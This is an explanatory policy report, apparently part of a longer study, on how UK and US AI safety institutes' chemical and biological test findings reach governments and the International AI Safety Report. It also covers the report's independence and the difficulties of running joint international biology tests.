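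The findings may still have considerable influence in private. In December 2025 Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so she could have taken unpublished findings directly to him. But this doesn't prove that any particular finding reached him or that he acted on it. When both a finding and the discussion of it are secret, outsiders can't tell whether ministers acted on a warning or ignored it.

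The American institute's influence became harder to judge in the autumn of 2026. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the government had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the same Associated Press story, attributes this to two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings, including on biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

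An institute with the President's attention might affect more decisions while publishing less about the reasons for them. In August, Congress had already begun asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on certain AI systems.

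## How do international assessments use the findings?

The International AI Safety Report, the main international assessment of the risks of advanced AI, makes little use of the institutes' chemical and biological results. The 2026 edition bases its claims about what models can do in this field on developers' own tests and independent studies. UK AISI helps to run the report, so readers could reasonably ask whether the institute influences its content. UK AISI also tests models jointly with institutes in other countries, but the 2025 joint exercises did not cover chemistry or biology.

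### A summary of published research

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out of this agreement and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. It names the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as its inspiration. Like the IPCC's reports, it summarises existing research and contains no new experiments.

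International assessments can cite an institute's finding only if the institute has published it. UK AISI's unpublished biology results for o1, for example, can't be included, however important they are.

### The interim report of May 2024

The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), by Bengio and 74 other experts, concluded that general-purpose AI did not present "a clear current threat" in biology. They based this on a lack of evidence. The few existing studies, including one by RAND, did not clearly show that models helped malicious actors obtain pathogens more than the internet did. Nobody had tested whether models helped with practical laboratory work. The experts did not assess chemical weapons because they found too little research.

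They did not treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. They wrote that future threats were hard to rule out, and they doubted that statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk. A small study can easily miss a dangerous effect, as the later laboratory trials showed.

None of the assessment's uplift evidence came from the institutes. UK AISI published its first chemical and biological results that same month, too late for the assessment to make much use of them. But UK AISI later studied some of the gaps listed in the assessment. For instance, experts agreed that models able to interpret images would give better help with failed experiments, but nobody had tested this. UK AISI later tested it, and also studied novices doing practical work in the laboratory.

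### The January 2025 report

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, 16 days after the institutes published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days before they published the one on o1. That left little time to use the Sonnet report, and the edition could not have used the o1 report.

OpenAI announced early results for o3 after the experts had finished their risk assessments, and Bengio (2025) added a note to the *International AI Safety Report* warning that AI had become more capable since then. He pointed out that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as biological attacks. There was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world. One of the best-known biology results in the next edition, a year later, came from o3.

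### Whose evidence is in the 2026 report?

By February 2026 the report's conclusions were more worrying. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The table shows where the evidence for its main claims came from.

| Claim in the 2026 report | Whose evidence |
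|---|---|
| Models match or exceed experts on many benchmarks | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the chart of scores over time |
| o3 outperformed 94% of experts at virology troubleshooting | Independent researchers |
| Models gave people substantial help with stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon | Anthropic |
| Earlier studies found little or no uplift | RAND and OpenAI |
| Companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | The companies themselves |
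| 23% of the best biological AI tools had high potential for misuse | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe |

No test by a UK or US institute supports any of these claims. Most of the evidence on general-purpose models comes from the companies that sell them. The independent work is strongest on specialised biological tools. It found that 23% of leading tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of leading tools were both (0.23 × 0.615).

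*Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, a 2026 University of Virginia commentary, describes the year between the two full reports as "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, calling the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and saying that larger studies are needed. They also point out that people making a weapon would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

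Some of the international assessments' wording still makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. They describe Anthropic's study as a "real-world uplift study", meaning that people took part, but the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The 94% figure is also easy to misread. Experts average about 22% on this virology test, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

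The report came out too early to include the best evidence on laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues mention a study of novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet available. This was almost certainly the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit from models on its main outcome. The next edition will have to weigh that result against the large effects found in studies of written plans.

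### What became of UK AISI's findings?

In its May 2024 update, UK AISI concluded that people could use the models it tested to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. Bengio and colleagues cite the update in the 2026 report, but in the section on cyber attacks rather than the one on biology and chemistry. They use it to support the point that a test score can understate the risk if the model fails at something a human user could easily have handled.

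The 2026 report's sentence about models matching or exceeding experts is the closest equivalent to UK AISI's biology finding. Both are about knowledge, and neither implies that a novice could make a weapon. UK AISI reported how many experts it used and what resources they had, but the 2026 report's chart shows several companies' expert baselines as a single line at 100%. The caption omits who the experts were, what resources they had and how well they scored.

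Bengio and colleagues report the institute's advice on method more faithfully. Its July 2025 post on elicitation gave figures for how much a model's performance can improve with better prompts and tools. They cite this post when they warn that tests may understate risk by "failing to elicit the model's true capabilities", but they omit the figures. They also give the warning only for cyber tests, though it applies just as well to biology.

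The Trends report's findings are probably absent because of timing. The biology and chemistry section cites work from as late as November 2025, and UK AISI published the Trends report in December. The report's finding that models helped non-experts write feasible protocols would have been useful, because the section's main positive result on uplift came from a developer.

Timing can't explain why the 2024 results are absent. The writers may have preferred newer models. UK AISI also makes its results harder to use by choosing not to name the models. Bengio and colleagues complain that testers report their chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them "entirely due to sensitivity concerns". When a government institute withholds its results, an international assessment has to rely more on the companies' own figures.

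### Is the report independent of UK AISI?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Bengio's office, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describe the institute's role differently. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a UK AISI web page about the interim report, says the institute coordinated it. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from Bengio's office, says the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition and that the secretariat sits in UK AISI "to provide operational support". Nine of the secretariat's 14 members came from UK AISI, and the other five came from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

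The secretariat's "operational support" included organising the expert review of the January 2025 report. Whoever organises a review can affect which objections the writers hear, even without changing the text. The interim report also thanks UK AISI for comments and feedback, so the institute commented on the content as well as helping to run the project.

The main safeguard is that outsiders write the report. None of the 2026 edition's writers lists UK AISI as an employer, though one works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body. Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not endorse the final report. Governments have less control over this report than over IPCC reports, whose main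 summaries they approve line by line.

Governments and companies could try to influence the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but they could not overrule its writers. Industry leaders commented on drafts, and the writers acted on comments where they thought it necessary. The advisory panel included one official from DSIT and one from the US Department of Commerce, then the parent departments of the two institutes. The AI Safety Institute therefore overstated the report's independence when it said that "there was no industry or government influence over the content".

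Official praise for the report is not always independent. The UK government's press release on the interim report quoted two of the report's senior advisers: Andrew Yao, who called it "timely and authoritative", and Marietje Schaake, who stressed the need for independent research.

Disagreement among the writers probably protects against a one-sided report better than the official assurances do. Bengio and colleagues cite a paper co-written by Richard Moulange for the view that AI makes biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier to develop, and one co-written by three other writers, Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, for the view that novices would still face serious obstacles. A draft that heavily favoured either view would have met objections from within the team.

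The 2026 report's coverage of chemistry and biology shows no sign of favouring UK AISI, because none of its main claims about capability or uplift depends on the institute's tests. The developers' involvement is a bigger concern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the report and also supplied the data for its chart of biology and chemistry scores. Two of the researchers who built the virology test, Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, were informal reviewers. The field is so small that reviewers with no stake in the evidence would probably lack the necessary expertise.

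It is harder to tell whether UK AISI influenced the choice of subjects. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models and drops several topics covered in 2025, including bias, privacy and copyright. This brings it closer to the institute's focus on security. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and wanted to complement a separate UN panel. There is no evidence that UK AISI asked for the change.

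### The international network's joint tests

UK AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members run joint exercises to compare and improve their methods. The first took place in November 2024.

The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

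The same nine members ran the third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise's aim as refining best practice for testing. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber security. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not listed as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises.

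Neither exercise tested chemical or biological capabilities. The network's 2026 guidance on elicitation could help members design such tests, but it is advice on method, not a joint test. The closest precedent is the US and UK institutes' work on Sonnet and o1, though each ran its own biology tests.

### Why a joint biology test is difficult

Tests of chemical and biological capabilities are harder to share than tests of language or fraud. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how AI can help with weapons, or publish what they find, could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Officials may also not be allowed to show classified information to another country's institute.

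Each additional member also makes a leak more likely. Suppose every institute that holds a set of sensitive questions has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If two institutes hold the set, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. With nine, as in the 2025 exercises, it is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

The 2% is invented, but the risk grows in much the same way whatever the true figure.

Members could avoid this problem by using harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or UK AISI's petunia task. They could share these tasks freely and compare how they prompt the model and grade its answers, though the results might not apply to dangerous work.

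Members could also test the same model with their own secret questions and share only the scores. This would protect the questions, but if two institutes got different results, neither could check whether the other's test was at fault. An open-weight model would be the easiest to use, because no member would need permission to test it.
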